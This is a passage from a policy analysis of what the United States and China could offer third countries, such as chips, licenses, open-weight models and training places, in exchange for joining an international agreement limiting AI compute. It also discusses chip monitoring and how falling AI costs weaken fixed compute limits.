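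In Southeast Asia, by contrast, the United States has tightened its export rules, which gives it more to offer. Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia could buy most advanced chips without a license until November 2026. They now need licenses, so a promise of quick approval would be worth a lot to them. seldon.report's *Nvidia halts chip shipments to south-east Asia* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that Nvidia told server makers, including Dell and Supermicro, to stop shipping to all four countries while it worked out how to comply. Banks had also withheld about $500 million from a Singapore cloud company that planned to lease compute to ByteDance.

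A state might reasonably doubt how long such an offer would last. The Straits Times reports in *US to curb China's access to AI chips as Trump heads to Asia* (2026) that Washington published the rule just as President Trump left for a trip that included a meeting with Xi Jinping. A later deal between the two powers could loosen the restrictions for everyone. If Malaysia's government had already accepted limits on AI in return for licenses, its neighbors would then get the same access to chips without accepting those limits.

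The American AI Exports Program, which President Trump created by executive order in July 2025, is the main official scheme for offering more than chips. Groups of companies propose packages of chips, cloud services, models, security measures and applications, and the government can support those it selects with loans, guarantees and diplomatic help. The program is meant to spread American technology, an aim that the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) repeats even while announcing new restrictions. An agreement to limit AI could use the same packages and financing, but it would have to add conditions that the program was not designed to impose.

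Money is unlikely to be the main obstacle. At the price of a B300, about $16,000 per H100e, chips equal to the middle estimate would cost around $14 billion. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. But owners would want more than the purchase price, because compute is scarce. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2. That would be $50,000 per H100e each year if it covered only Colossus 1, so the true rate is lower. Even at $50,000, paying owners to leave 0.8 million H100e idle would cost about $40 billion a year, which the United States could afford if it thought the matter urgent.

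### What China can offer

China has few chips to spare. Its companies get about half of their compute by smuggling chips or renting them abroad, so any exports would take chips from Chinese developers who are already short of them. A tenth of Huawei's expected output in 2026 would be about 88,000 H100e, which Nvidia produces in about a day and a half. Washington authorized the same amount of compute in Nvidia chips for G42 in a single allocation in November 2025.

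China probably couldn't give other countries the 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong, because American export law would still apply if someone sent them to a third country. Crawford relays that Beijing itself had not approved large-scale imports, although several big internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s. Beijing may be withholding approval to protect demand for Chinese chips. If so, it might prefer to sell Huawei hardware abroad even while supplies at home are tight, to build up users of Huawei's software. Such sales would be useful industrial policy but too small to change a partner's standing in frontier AI.

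Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, are a more attractive offer. Many of the best are Chinese, and a government can run one on its own hardware without fearing that a foreign company will cut it off. But they are a weak inducement, because a state that refuses China's terms can download the same files as one that accepts them. China could make help with hosting, adaptation or local languages conditional, but those services are worth much less than the model. Its companies also have less money for subsidies. Epoch AI finds that the six leading Chinese AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

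China has also pledged 5,000 AI training places. Divided equally among the 36 identified WAICO members other than China, that would be about 140 places per country. This could meaningfully improve the ability of a country like Laos or Lesotho to use AI. It wouldn't produce a frontier laboratory, because participants are unlikely to get experience with very large training runs, either in the courses or at home.

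These offers may still be better for most developing countries than anything the United States has proposed to them, since those countries want affordable AI more than they want to be at the frontier. But they hold almost none of the reachable compute.

### Whether chips defeat the purpose

An offer of chips can increase the capacity that an agreement is meant to limit. G42's allocation was more than three times the 26,000 H100e that Microsoft had installed or had licenses to install in the UAE at the time. It was 5,500 times the 16 H100e that the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would allow outside monitored sites.

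The damage depends on what the agreement limits. While chipmakers are selling everything they can make, sending chips to Abu Dhabi leaves fewer for other buyers, and the world total stays about the same. The offer therefore does little harm if the goal is to slow the growth of that total, but it works against the goal of keeping the number of possible frontier developers small, because it moves compute from companies that already have plenty to a newcomer.

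Some of the chips may also be sent on to other countries, as trade records compared by Juniewicz suggest may have happened with some of Malaysia's imports. An exporter could require location verification, which Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, describes as a way for regulators to determine where chips are. This would help catch diversion, but it wouldn't show whether a chip in its permitted location was serving a hospital or training a prohibited model. The agreement would still need inspectors or some way of monitoring what the chips are used for.

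The type of chip matters too. A shipment of 100,000 H20s would add just 15,000 H100e by the usual measure, but it would give a country a lot of capacity to run AI services, because H20s are good at serving models despite their low rated speed. The distinction between training and inference chips is less useful than it was, because part of training now resembles inference.

Access to models hosted elsewhere avoids most of these problems, but several governments have become wary of depending on it since Washington blocked access to Fable. As a compromise, a state could keep its own chips in a jointly monitored data center. A foreign company couldn't switch the chips off remotely, and the other parties could check what the state ran on them.

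### Small holders and falling costs

On these figures, third states other than the chip suppliers seem to matter very little. They could commit perhaps 2% of the world's running compute, and their chance of catching up is shrinking because the compute used for frontier training grows fivefold a year, while the world's new compute grows 2.5-fold. The strongest objection is that a state could become dangerous by reaching a particular level of capability below the frontier, and reaching that level takes less and less compute.

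*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model did so for 0.04 cents a question.

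That rate would quickly defeat any fixed limit on compute. Imagine a fleet of AI agents that could do serious harm and takes 100,000 H100e to run today. Hardware gets about 1.49 times cheaper a year for the same speed, so the compute needed would fall by a factor of about 13 ÷ 1.49, or 8.7, if profit margins stayed the same:

| Years from now | H100e needed for the same fleet |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 |
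| 1 | 11,500 |
| 2 | 1,300 |
| 3 | 150 |
| 4 | 17 |

In the third year, the fleet would fit under the American limit of about 760 H100e for Chinese customers. After four years, it would nearly fit under the draft agreement's limit of 16 H100e. Kazakhstan's national supercomputer, with 500 to 1,000 H100e, could run the fleet after a little over two years.

The real decline would probably be slower. Roodman and Bye found that the cost of a given score falls about 75-fold a year at first but only 4.7-fold a year two years later, perhaps because companies charge a premium for a new capability until competitors match it. If so, part of the early drop comes from shrinking profits and doesn't reduce the number of chips required.

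Other ways of measuring prices give very different rates. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates that prices fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark and 3.2-fold a year on another. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) built an index from more than 21,000 posted prices and found that prices adjusted for quality fell by about half each year. But the price buyers paid per completed task had stopped falling, because newer models use more tokens (the fragments of text that companies charge for) to reason through a problem.

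A hostile group would look for the cheapest adequate model, which is what Roodman and Bye measure. But breaking into a power company's network is a long, open-ended task, and its cost may change more like Zhu's figures than like the price of a multiple-choice answer. A 13-fold annual decline is probably near the fast end for that kind of work. Even if the cost fell only threefold a year, the example fleet would shrink from 100,000 H100e to about 6,100 in four years, after the same adjustment for cheaper hardware.

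Tabarrok (2026) argues in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* that cheaper AI also helps the frontier companies, so open models threaten them less than it seems. This is a good argument about competition, but it applies to security only where defenders can use the better models to stay ahead, as they might in finding and fixing software flaws. It applies less well to biological weapons, where a fixed level of skill may be enough to cause a disaster however capable the best models have become.

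Falling costs do not make third states' chip stocks more important, though. A small holder of chips can't run a cheap model until somebody has trained it and released or lost the weights. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* found that the best open models able to run on a single consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less. A group can run such a model on a gaming computer, so no inducement to the UAE or Malaysia about data centers would stop it. The decisions of developers who publish weights, many of them in China, matter most.

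Third states could contribute enforcement. If small amounts of compute become dangerous, an agreement would need laws and inspectors in nearly every country, and Kazakhstan's signature would be worth almost as much as Germany's. Washington or Beijing would then be paying many governments to police computers, and chips would be an odd form of payment because they would add to the compute that needs policing.
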